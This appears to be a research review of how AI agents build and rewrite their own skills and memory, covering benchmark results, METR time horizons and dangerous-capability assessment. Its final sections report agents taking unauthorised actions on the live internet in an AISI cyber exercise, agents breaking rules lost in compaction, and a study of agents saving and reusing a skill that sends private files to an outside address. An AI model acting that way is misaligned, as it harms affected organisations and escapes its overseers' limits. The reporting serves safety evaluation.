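On SkillsBench, restoring the items found in no draft recovered 8.8 points, twice as many as restoring the other lost items. The study's figures imply that there were also about 1.8 times as many of these items, so the two groups may have been worth about the same per item.

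A test that deleted equal amounts of text gives better evidence that the expert's details matter more. Guo and colleagues cut just under a quarter of the text in the original skills, removing either the expert's details, which appeared in no draft, or the same number of words from the rest. Averaged over two models, deleting the expert's details lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, while deleting other text raised it by 0.6. The difference amounts to four or five tasks, each run only once, so its exact size is uncertain.

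The effect was larger with written rules for customer-service agents at an airline and a shop, which a model can't work out from general knowledge. After thirty rewrites of the rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the lost rules that the model would not have written itself raised the rate to 37.8%, compared with 19.5% for restoring the other lost rules.

Restoring every lost item did not return scores on any of the three benchmarks to their original level, so text that the models added or rearranged may also do some harm. Without feedback, the safest course may be to leave the expert's text alone. Guo and colleagues' own method, SkillDiff, does this and compares the skill with ten drafts, tags the items that none of them contains, and adds an instruction to follow those items exactly. Pass rates on SkillsBench rose by an average of 4.8 points. GPT-5.6 Luna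 gained 12.6 points, and the other five models gained an average of 3.2, or about three tasks. The comparison was with an unmarked skill, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the right items from the effect of telling the agent to follow the skill closely.

### How a whole library declines

A library can lose value even if nobody rewrites its skills. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose library could hold a limited number of skills. The agent worked on algebra, then geometry, then number theory, and wrote new skills from its failures. When the library was full, the agent deleted the skills it used least. Recent use doesn't show whether later tasks will need a skill. After moving to number theory, the agent stopped using some of its geometry skills and eventually deleted them.

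Losing old skills had a small measured effect. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that merged related skills to save space and protected those with a good record. It finished between 0.3 and 2.6 points higher, depending on the subject and model. The largest gains were in number theory, the most recent subject, so preserving old skills can't be the main reason for them. Mathematics was one of the fields where curated skills helped least in SkillsBench, so losing a skill may do more harm in fields where skills help more.

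Merging skills also reduces the overlap that builds up when an agent saves a new skill after every task. *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares skills by name, description and instructions, and combines the most similar pairs into broader ones. A broader skill covers more tasks but gives less specific help with each. Agents using the merged library solved slightly fewer programming problems than agents with no skills (54.7% against 56.6% for a small model, and 78.0% against 79.7% for a larger one). Merging may not be the cause, since the library came from a different collection of problems.

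Skills also affect one another, so a test of the whole library can be misleading. Suppose a library scores 60, and 64 after the agent adds a new skill. An older skill may now conflict with the new one, so that deleting the older skill would raise the score to 66. The two totals, 60 and 64, give no hint of this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, therefore measure the contribution of each skill *s* by removing it from the library *B* and repeating the test:

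$$\Delta_s = V(B) - V(B \setminus \{s\})$$

Here *V* is the score. In an agent that answered questions about long conversations, an automatic check accepted a new skill because the total score rose by 0.006. By the measure above, the skill contributed −0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. An older skill for inserting facts into memory contributed 0.084, but only 0.018 without one particular other skill. Measuring contributions this way takes many runs. Even with 314 questions, Zhao and colleagues could measure one skill's contribution only to within about 0.04, so they would have missed most small harms.

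Choosing the right skill should also become harder as a library grows. If each irrelevant skill had a 1% chance of looking suitable for a task, an agent with 20 such skills would be misled on at most about one task in five. With 500, it would face an average of five false matches per task. Li surveyed 124 papers and concluded that searching a library can become less reliable as the library grows. Li also cites a benchmark in which agents often used their skills but benefited little.

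It is less clear how much harm wrong choices cause. Guo and colleagues had a model pick one skill for each task in advance, so their results don't include that harm. An agent can also find the right skill and not follow it. In SkillsBench, agents running in Codex often acknowledged a skill and then solved the task their own way.

### Learned skills that beat no skills

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillLearnBench* that self-written skills can help a great deal. Six models wrote skills for 20 tasks, using one example of each task. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 then applied the skills to 100 examples. In the simplest method, the model wrote the skill in one pass. With self-feedback, it tried the task, reviewed its own run and revised the skill. With teacher feedback, it could question a teacher that had the human-written skill but gave only hints. With Skill Creator, a procedure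 from Anthropic, the model analysed the task, wrote the skill and checked it in stages.

| Source of the skills | Examples solved | Share of skills the agent used |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 10.2% | – |
| One pass | 30.4% | 71.0% |
| Self-feedback | 31.1% | 66.9% |
| Teacher feedback | 27.5% | 60.2% |
| Skill Creator | 27.3% | 84.5% |
| Human-written | 74.5% | 87.7% |

All 24 combinations of the four methods and six models beat the agent without skills. Each method came first with at least one model. The best combination closed about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written skills.

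The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference from SkillsBench, where skills written in one pass were useless. Zhong and colleagues adapted 17 of their 20 tasks from SkillsBench but kept only examples that an agent failed at least half the time without a skill. If an agent succeeds only 10% of the time without a skill, a bad skill can lower its success rate by at most 10 percentage points. All four methods still did worse than no skill in the category that covered organising files and running a simulation. The methods helped most with tasks that follow a fixed routine, such as filling in forms.

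More examples did not produce better skills in a small test with one model and one category. Skills written from a single example solved 57% of the test examples, while skills written from three solved 23%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model dropped specific details to make the skill fit every example. Repeated rewriting can cause a similar loss of detail, but here the model wrote each skill only once.

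### Feedback that improves skills

SkillLearnBench offers mixed evidence on whether skills improve only with outside help, though it is often cited as showing that they do. The supporting evidence comes from a side test with one model and one category of tasks. Over four rounds, skills revised through self-feedback improved briefly and then got much worse, while skills revised with a teacher kept improving. In the main results, however, teacher feedback did slightly worse than self-feedback. The teacher's hints led to skills that covered more of the necessary steps, but the agent used those skills less often.

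Stronger evidence comes from methods that learn from scored runs. *SkillCAT* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on spreadsheet tasks and questions about Wikipedia tables. Trace2Skill draws an edit from each run and merges the edits without testing them one by one. EvoSkill and SkillOpt use a separate set of tasks to decide which changes to keep. The table shows average scores for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

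| Starting skill and model | No skill | Starting skill | Trace2Skill | EvoSkill | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, 35B | 16% | 9% | 32% | 42% | 39% |
| Model-written, 35B | 16% | 20% | 32% | 51% | 43% |
| Human-written, 122B | 25% | 62% | 70% | 66% | 69% |
| Model-written, 122B | 25% | 25% | 41% | 72% | 72% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where a skill that had been no better than having no skill became more useful than the human-written one. The two methods that tested their changes also did much better than Trace2Skill in three of the four rows, though they differ from it in other ways. When the larger model started with a good human-written skill, Trace2Skill did slightly better than both.

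SkillCAT runs each task several times and looks for where successful and failed runs diverge. It then edits the skill, repeats the task, and keeps the edit only if the agent succeeds. This raised the larger model's score with the human-written skill from 62% to 73%. The paper's headline gain of 49.69% is in percentage points, from 9% to 59%, and comes from the smaller model, which had done worse with the human-written skill than with none. Repeating the task can still let through an edit that changes nothing, or one that helps with that task but harms others.

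*A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes another method, SkillPivot, which finds the step where a failed run went wrong. A stronger model continues from that step, and if it reaches the known answer, the difference between the two endings is used to make a small edit to the skill. When a model instead revised skills by reflecting on the whole failed run, the new skills did worse than the originals, perhaps because the model also changed advice that had been working.

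Over six rounds, SkillPivot raised success on ToolQA, a set of questions that require searching data with tools, from 53.2% to 59.4%. On LogicBench, it raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.2%. Guo and colleagues had started from the same collection of expert skills, but without feedback their score fell from 86.2% to 71.4%. The models differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that repeated editing doesn't have to ruin a skill. Part of SkillPivot's improvement may be knowledge passed on by the stronger model, so it is less clearly a case of an agent improving itself.

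Skills can improve even when nobody checks the answers. SkillComposer can have an agent attempt a task, write a skill, and revise it after each new attempt at the same task. With a 27-billion-parameter model, success rose from 83.5% to 88.0% on customer-service tasks and from 79.7% to 83.1% on programming problems. New runs can supply facts that are not in the skill, such as how a tool responded. But Zhang and colleagues had already used scores to train the skill-writing model, on examples in which a new skill raised the pass rate. An untrained version gained less. The agent also practised on the same tasks used to score it, so the result doesn't show that its skills would help with later ones.

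Feng and colleagues tested SkillPivot by dividing the ToolQA benchmark into six groups of questions and learning from one group per round. After five rounds, success on those five groups had risen by an average of almost six percentage points. On the sixth group, which had not been used for learning, success rose from 54.6% to 58.9% by the third round but fell back to 54.8% by the fifth. A language model had approved every edit by reading the old and new versions of the skill, without running either.

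## Are these limits fundamental or temporary?

People can mean different things when they call these limits fundamental. They may mean that a limit holds for any system, including a person with a notebook, or only for language models whose weights stay fixed while they work. A limit might instead come from how developers currently train models and design harnesses, in which case a later generation could remove it. Anyone who has only a summary of a lost document cannot recover what the summary left out, so that limit holds for every system. But if an agent notices an error and keeps the false belief that caused it, better training might fix this.

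Fixed weights are probably less of a limit than they seem. Researchers who study continual learning, or how a system can keep learning without losing old abilities, long assumed that what a system learns goes into its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts memories and skill libraries as places where learning can accumulate. An agent that could update its weights might learn things that are hard to put into words, but it would risk catastrophic forgetting. The paper cites experiments in which models of 1 to 7 billion parameters got worse at reasoning and reading comprehension with continued fine-tuning, and the larger models lost more. In other experiments, mixing a little of the original training text into the new text almost eliminated the loss.

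### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that they do. A language model writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, LeCun reasoned, then the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

This is the formula $p^N$ again, with tokens in place of steps. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

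A long correct answer is consistent with the formula if *e* is small enough. If *e* were seven in a million, about half of all 100,000-token answers would be correct. The formula wrongly assumes that an answer can never return to the set of correct answers after leaving it. A model can write a wrong line in its reasoning, notice the mistake two lines later and correct it. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task in 30.5% of runs after a first mistake.

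How much recovery helps in a long run depends on whether any mistakes are permanent. Suppose an agent has a chance *q* = 0.01 of introducing an error at each clean step, and a chance *r* = 0.1 of removing it at each later step. Without recovery, it would have a 0.004% chance of being free of errors after 1,000 steps. If it can undo every mistake, that chance settles at *r*/(*q* + *r*), or 91%, however long the run lasts. But if some mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance still falls exponentially, though more slowly than without recovery.

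LeCun's argument therefore holds for irreversible errors, but it doesn't show how common such errors have to be. Developers can make them rarer by keeping backups and requiring a person to approve risky actions. But self-conditioning makes new errors more likely when the context already contains some.

### Does a summary have to lose something important?

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short proof that no lossy summary is safe for every future question. Let *H* be an agent's history and *C*(*H*) its summary. Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

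$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If two different histories produce the same summary, an agent with only that summary has no way to tell which answer is right when a later question has a different correct answer for each history.

In the date parser example, the agent tested the parser only on American rows that week, but its summary, "dates parsed and checked", would also fit if it had tested the parser on both branches' files. Even a much stronger model couldn't tell from the summary which had happened.

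The proof applies to any system that has only the summary. An agent that keeps the raw record can look up what the summary left out, and one that can reopen the original files may not even need the record. The proof also doesn't show how often the missing detail matters.

Keeping the raw record has a cost, because the agent has to store it, search it and read parts of it again. Chai and colleagues write the time for each lookup as

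$$T_{\text{text}} = T_{\text{retrieve}} + T_{\text{prefill}}(N_R)$$

where the first term is the search and the second is the time the model needs to process the $N_R$ retrieved tokens again. Their system, KVMEM, avoids the second term by saving the model's internal calculations for old text and loading them when they become relevant. These take up far more space than the text itself. With KVMEM, the model Qwen3.8-27B solved 48.4% of the tasks in a test of long software jobs, compared with 43.8% with compaction alone.

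On a laptop, KVMEM can give a model access to a million tokens of history, four times as many as fit in its context window. But when the storage is full, the system goes back to summarising the oldest text, and the proof applies again. Storage also doesn't help an agent that has no reason to search it, like the web-research agent whose summary had dropped the correct candidate.

### Can an agent learn by rewriting its own notes?

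An agent that rewrites its notes without external feedback gets no new information about the task. Information theory makes this exact. Let *θ* be a fact about the task that the model doesn't know, *M* the agent's memory, and *M′* a new version that the model writes from *M* alone. Then

$$I(\theta; M') \leq I(\theta; M)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, and it holds for any system. Suppose one British branch uses American software that writes the month first. No rewriting of notes about other branches can reveal that, so the agent has to look at the branch's data or ask someone.

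The inequality doesn't rule out other benefits of rewriting. The model can add knowledge from its training. If it rereads that it tested the parser on ten American rows, it may recall that British offices usually write the day first. It can also work out what its notes imply, as a sudoku player finds a solution that the clues already determine. And a short, clear note may be easier to use than a long one that contains more information.

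The inequality also doesn't explain why expert skills got worse when models rewrote them without feedback, as Guo and colleagues found. Under the inequality, a model could copy a skill word for word and lose nothing. The models lost information because they replaced unusual details with general advice, and developers might prevent that through training or by forbidding edits. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4's lessons got worse even though it had the correct solutions in every round, so a lack of information can't have caused the decline.

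*The Horizon Gap*, by Chen and colleagues, is more cautious. Citing earlier research, it says that self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning unless the model has something external to check it against. Self-correction could still work sometimes without an external check, especially when a mistake is easy to spot.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

There are also good reasons to expect these limits to weaken. When errors are independent, an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete runs about ten times as long. Developers can train models to manage their own context, and with one such method, CompactionRL, compaction no longer lowered the model's score. Both approaches depend on a better model, but engineers can also make a system more reliable without improving its parts.

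In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable components. If three components do the same calculation and each is wrong 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Repeating the vote at every stage can keep the error rate low in a machine of any size, if its components fail rarely enough and independently of one another. The components that count the votes can fail too, so the machine can't be more reliable than the last of them.

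Meyerson and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. It kept asking until one move had come up three more times than any other.

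If the model is right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), then a vote that requires a lead of *k* picks the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The model was wrong on about 0.2% of moves, so on its own it would typically have failed within the first thousand. With a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 120 million, and the whole run has a 99% chance of success. MAKER finished it without an error. Voting also adds fairly little computation, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

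The Towers of Hanoi is an unusually favourable task, however. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy, so it needed only the positions of the discs and the previous move to work out the next one. Each model call therefore started with a short, clean context and needed no notes. An agent investigating a fault in a large program can't divide its work so neatly, because each result changes what it should look at next.

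Voting also makes systematic errors worse. If a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, the same vote picks the right answer 23% of the time. In Kujanpää and colleagues' warehouse system, a vote could have confirmed the false condition that models kept adding to one of the tools.

### Where cheap checks exist

An agent doesn't need voting if it can easily and independently check whether it is right. A check is independent if it doesn't rely on any misunderstanding behind the agent's answer, which rules out many of the tests that an agent writes for its own code.

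| What the agent has to check | Cheap, independent check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in a formal language | A program that verifies every step | Whether the theorem says what the user meant |
| A software repair | The project's existing tests | Cases that no test covers |
| Monthly sales totals | The branches' own accounts | Errors that cancel out |
| A compacted history | The raw record, if the agent keeps it | Which details will matter later |
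| A lesson from past tasks | Earlier tasks with known answers | New kinds of task |
| A research direction or a business idea | None until the results come in | – |

Checks also matter for training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, explains that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Developers find the method harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. So the argument that training will remove today's limits is weakest for the jobs in the last row of the table.

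METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this kind of judgement in November 2026. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and poor results don't show that a check that takes little effort would have improved them.

### How fast time horizons are growing

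METR also publishes the best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear success criteria that a program can check.

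*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the subject, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, an ability LeCun's formula leaves out. METR later added more tasks and revised its estimates. The last row of the table comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the other rows come from METR's revision.

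| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reported that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon (the length of tasks AI can finish, measured in human working time) was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. Cotra, who works at METR,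 had predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

The intervals are wide because METR has had few very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are also estimates.

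Other choices in the analysis also change the estimated horizons. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% drop. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

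But a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon could start to grow faster or slower simply because of how difficulty changes with length.

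### Testing Ord's constant-hazard model

If an agent has a constant hazard for each minute of human time, as Ord proposed in 2025, and its 50% horizon is *h*, then its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under the model, agents are dependable only on tasks much shorter than their horizon. An agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 1 hour 37 minutes, 90% of the time on 46-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on 4-minute tasks. This does not imply a permanent limit, because *h* can keep growing from one AI model to the next.

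METR's own data contradict the simplest version of this model. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 solved about a third of these tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chance of failure depended only on a task's length, GPT-5 would have had between a 40% and a 63% chance of solving each one. METR normally runs each task six times, so all six results would have matched on at most about 7% of the tasks, rather than on two thirds of them.

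Much of what looks like a steady risk of failure therefore comes from mixing tasks the model can do with tasks it can't. This mix could also explain why the risk seemed to fall during a task when Ord revisited his model of steady risk. The repeated runs on Toolathlon avoid this problem and suggest that the risk rises after a stray step. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so Ord's prediction for very dependable work is largely untested.

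### Why longer horizons don't show that self-built memory works

A model can have a long time horizon without any memory of earlier tasks. METR's runs are independent and its tasks are self-contained, so the results don't depend on lessons or skills from previous jobs. METR also counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them at the same time. Yet repeated work like this is where an agent would build up a library of lessons, and where Zhang and colleagues saw performance rise and then fall.

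METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A model might finish a task that takes a person five hours within a single context window and never need compaction. METR also picks a suitable harness for each model before the main test, so a longer horizon can reflect a better model, a better harness, or both. Chen and colleagues note that the same model can finish longer tasks in a better harness.

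Work inside a company depends more on what someone learned earlier than benchmark tasks do, and AI models do much worse at it than the benchmark suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's on internal tasks of about 9 minutes. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

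Poor memory could explain part of this gap, but so could vague instructions or employees who know the project and work faster than METR's contractors. The benchmark horizon may also be too long. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because METR doesn't allow for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If so, the gap at OpenAI would shrink to about threefold.

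Horizons may also become less meaningful as they grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra wonders whether the concept stops making sense for jobs that take several weeks. Almost nobody can split up an hour of debugging, but a project of several months usually has parts that different workers can do separately. A team of agents might complete such a project even if each could work for only a day. The team would still need a dependable way to pass on what each agent had learned, and METR's measure doesn't test that.

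Only a comparison with the no-memory baseline, continued for long enough to see whether an early gain lasts, can show that self-built memory works.

### What has changed with stronger models

The evidence so far doesn't fully fit either the view that these limits are fundamental or the view that they are temporary. If they came only from today's training and design, self-built aids should do less harm as models improve, whereas fundamental limits should still affect stronger models, though perhaps later.

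Some problems have disappeared or nearly disappeared. Planted errors did not affect the thinking models in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, and GPT-6 Astra completed five simulated years of Vending-Bench 2 without the collapses seen in 2025. These results are evidence that the limits are temporary, but neither test required an agent to keep revising lessons across many tasks.

When agents did revise their lessons, stronger models reached higher peaks but still declined afterwards. Over the 400 steps of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 peaked far higher than GLM 5.2, but it peaked sooner and finished below its own baseline without memory. In Song and colleagues' tests on simulated websites, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, also did worse with lessons it could repeatedly rewrite than with no lessons.

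These comparisons make strong models look worse in one respect, because a model that solves 78% of tasks without memory can gain at most 22 points from memory but could lose 78. Even if its lessons were no worse than a weaker model's, there would be fewer failures for them to fix and more successes for them to disrupt. This is another reason to report gain and regression separately.

On other tests, scores have barely risen. GPT-6 Astra's strict score on SlopCodeBench, for example, was 1.5 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Scoring this strictly may hide progress, but an uncorrected mistake can keep doing harm in a real project that lasts for months.

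### Limits that depend on feedback and evidence

These results better fit a position between the two views, that an agent can keep improving for a long time if it gets external feedback and preserves the evidence behind its lessons, but will eventually be misled if it lacks either. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes either way, but without feedback or evidence it couldn't reliably find the ones that remain.

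Several experiments support this. Xiong and colleagues' hospital agent did far better when it stored only runs that matched known answers than when it stored every run, so preserving evidence is not enough if much of it is wrong. Expert logic skills got worse when models rewrote them blindly, but similar skills improved when Feng and colleagues used scored runs to guide small edits. In Zhang and colleagues' puzzles, agents given the raw trajectories did far better than agents given only the lessons distilled from them.

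GPT-5.4's puzzle lessons deteriorated even though it had reliable feedback and the original evidence. The feedback was on its solutions, and nothing tested whether the new lessons helped solve puzzles. The Janus controller, which does test doubtful updates, raised accuracy. An agent therefore needs feedback on its lessons as well as on its answers.

This view is also easier to test than the other two. Researchers could give successive generations of models the same memory system for several months, and vary whether they have external feedback and access to their old records. If a strong model kept improving without either, the limits would depend on the model. If a model with both still declined, the cause would have to be something else in how agents write or use their lessons.

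## What do these failures mean for assessing dangerous capabilities?

An AI system could contribute to serious harm as a person's tool or by taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's public report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, describes how OpenAI prepares for both. An agent acting without authorisation might start without the necessary ability and gain it during the attempt by writing tools, recording what works and reusing both, in which case a test at the start would miss part of the danger.

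Errors in the tools and notes that an agent makes for itself could stop its abilities from growing before it becomes dangerous, but an assessor can't assume that they will. Some agents improve a great deal before they decline, and a harmful act may need only a short period of high ability.

Agents have already taken unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs took 19 such actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent also left behind accounts and files that agents in other runs later found and used. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution.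 The agents were trying to complete the exercise, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

There is weaker evidence that AI agents carry out harmful plans over long periods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no strategic deception over long periods. But Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

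### Start, peak and final ability

Let *A*(*t*) be an agent's chance of completing a new task when it begins with a copy of the tools and memory it has built after *t* steps of work. An assessor can measure this at the start, *A*(0), at the end of a run of *T* steps, *A*(*T*), or at the best point along the way:

$$A_{\text{peak}} = \max_{0 \le t \le T} A(t)$$

The figures in this table are invented. Suppose an assessor requires stronger safeguards for any agent that can complete 40% of a set of dangerous test tasks.

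| Steps of work before the test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 50 | 35% |
| 100 | 45% |
| 200 | 30% |
| 400 | 20% |

The agent was above the limit at step 100, but tests at the start and end would both give 20%, and the assessor would conclude that the agent's tools and memory made no difference. The performance of Zhang and colleagues' puzzle-solving agent on GLM 5.2 followed a curve of the same shape.

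The final score matters most if the harmful act has to come at the end of a long run. The peak score matters more if the agent can act at any time, or if someone saves a copy of its memory from step 100 and restores it later. But an agent may not know when it has reached its peak, since finding out would require the same kind of test that the assessor needs.

An agent's peak ability during a run is harder to measure than its ability at the start or end, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. An assessor can correct for this by using one set of tasks to find the peak and a different set to measure ability there.

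Averaging several runs can understate an agent's peak performance. Suppose three runs each reach 60% at a different checkpoint and score 30% at the other two. The average is 40% at every checkpoint, although every run reached 60%. Assessors therefore need to look at the peaks of individual runs as well as the average curve.

### What evaluators disclose

OpenAI describes its capability results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound, because longer runs or a different harness could reveal more ability. In one expert-supervised test, the agent worked in the Codex harness with up to 64 subagents and no expert advice. It developed a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. The agent adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It built on its earlier work, but OpenAI reports no run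 that started with the official release, so it's unclear from these times how much that work helped.

AISI and Irregular, a security company, have studied how success depends on the length of a run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes attempts of up to 50 million tokens, with compaction to keep the history within the context window. Newer models kept improving at token budgets where older ones gained little. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a risk assessment. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so these longer tests are affordable.

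AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and plotted the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent. The models were still making progress as budgets rose towards 100 million tokens. For its time-horizon estimates, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit they succeeded too often to calculate a horizon.

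These curves are the closest evaluators have come to measuring ability during a run, but they show cumulative progress. A task still counts as solved even if the agent's ability later collapses, so the curve can level off but never fall. Levelling off doesn't prove that ability has declined, because the remaining tasks are probably the hardest. To measure *A*(*t*), an evaluator would have to copy the agent's tools and memory at several points and test each copy on new tasks.

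Neither OpenAI's capability results for GPT-6 Astra nor AISI's work on token budgets includes such a measurement. Without one, assessors cannot tell whether an agent's own tools and memory would take it past a danger threshold. Even basic information is sometimes missing. AISI notes that some organisations now report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, but that the practice is not yet consistent.

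### Safety rules lost in compaction

An agent doesn't necessarily become safer when its abilities decline. The process that makes it forget part of its task can also make it forget a rule about what it must not do.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after compaction, using seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as never to send email outside the company, then did a long stretch of harmless work, and finally received a request that would break the rule. No agent broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given it.

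When Chen gave a GLM-5.1 agent a summary that omitted a rule, the agent broke the rule in 60% of runs. It never did so when the rule was restored to the same summary, so the omission caused the violations. Violations also depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. The GLM-5.1 agent broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. A safety test that lets the agent see the full history would miss this problem.

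Compaction did the most damage to rules that a model would not follow without being told. Violations of company policies, such as a spending limit, rose by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing private data, rose by only 6 points. Models often follow these general rules because of their training. Repeated compaction made the problem worse, and the violation rate reached 78% after four compactions.

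Chen deliberately made the summaries very short. When they could be up to 300 words, the violation rate was only 7%. Inserting the rule word for word after each compaction brought violations back to zero in the main tests and added only about 47 tokens. In a separate test, agents given this remedy still completed 99% of the permitted actions. But the harness must be able to identify which sentences are rules, so the remedy doesn't cover expectations that nobody has written down.

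### Unsafe skills that agents save and reuse

An agent can also become more useful and more harmful at the same time. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) examined what happens when an agent completes a harmful task and saves the procedure as a skill. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a project in a way that also sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. When someone later asks only for the standard setup, the agent follows the skill and sends the files out again.

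The study used 525 tasks in 25 sequences of 21. Each sequence alternated three blocks of three harmful tasks with three blocks of three related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over from one task to the next, so the researchers could check separately whether an agent had written an unsafe skill, whether it had retrieved the skill, and whether it had caused harm by following it. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and six methods for writing skills, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7.

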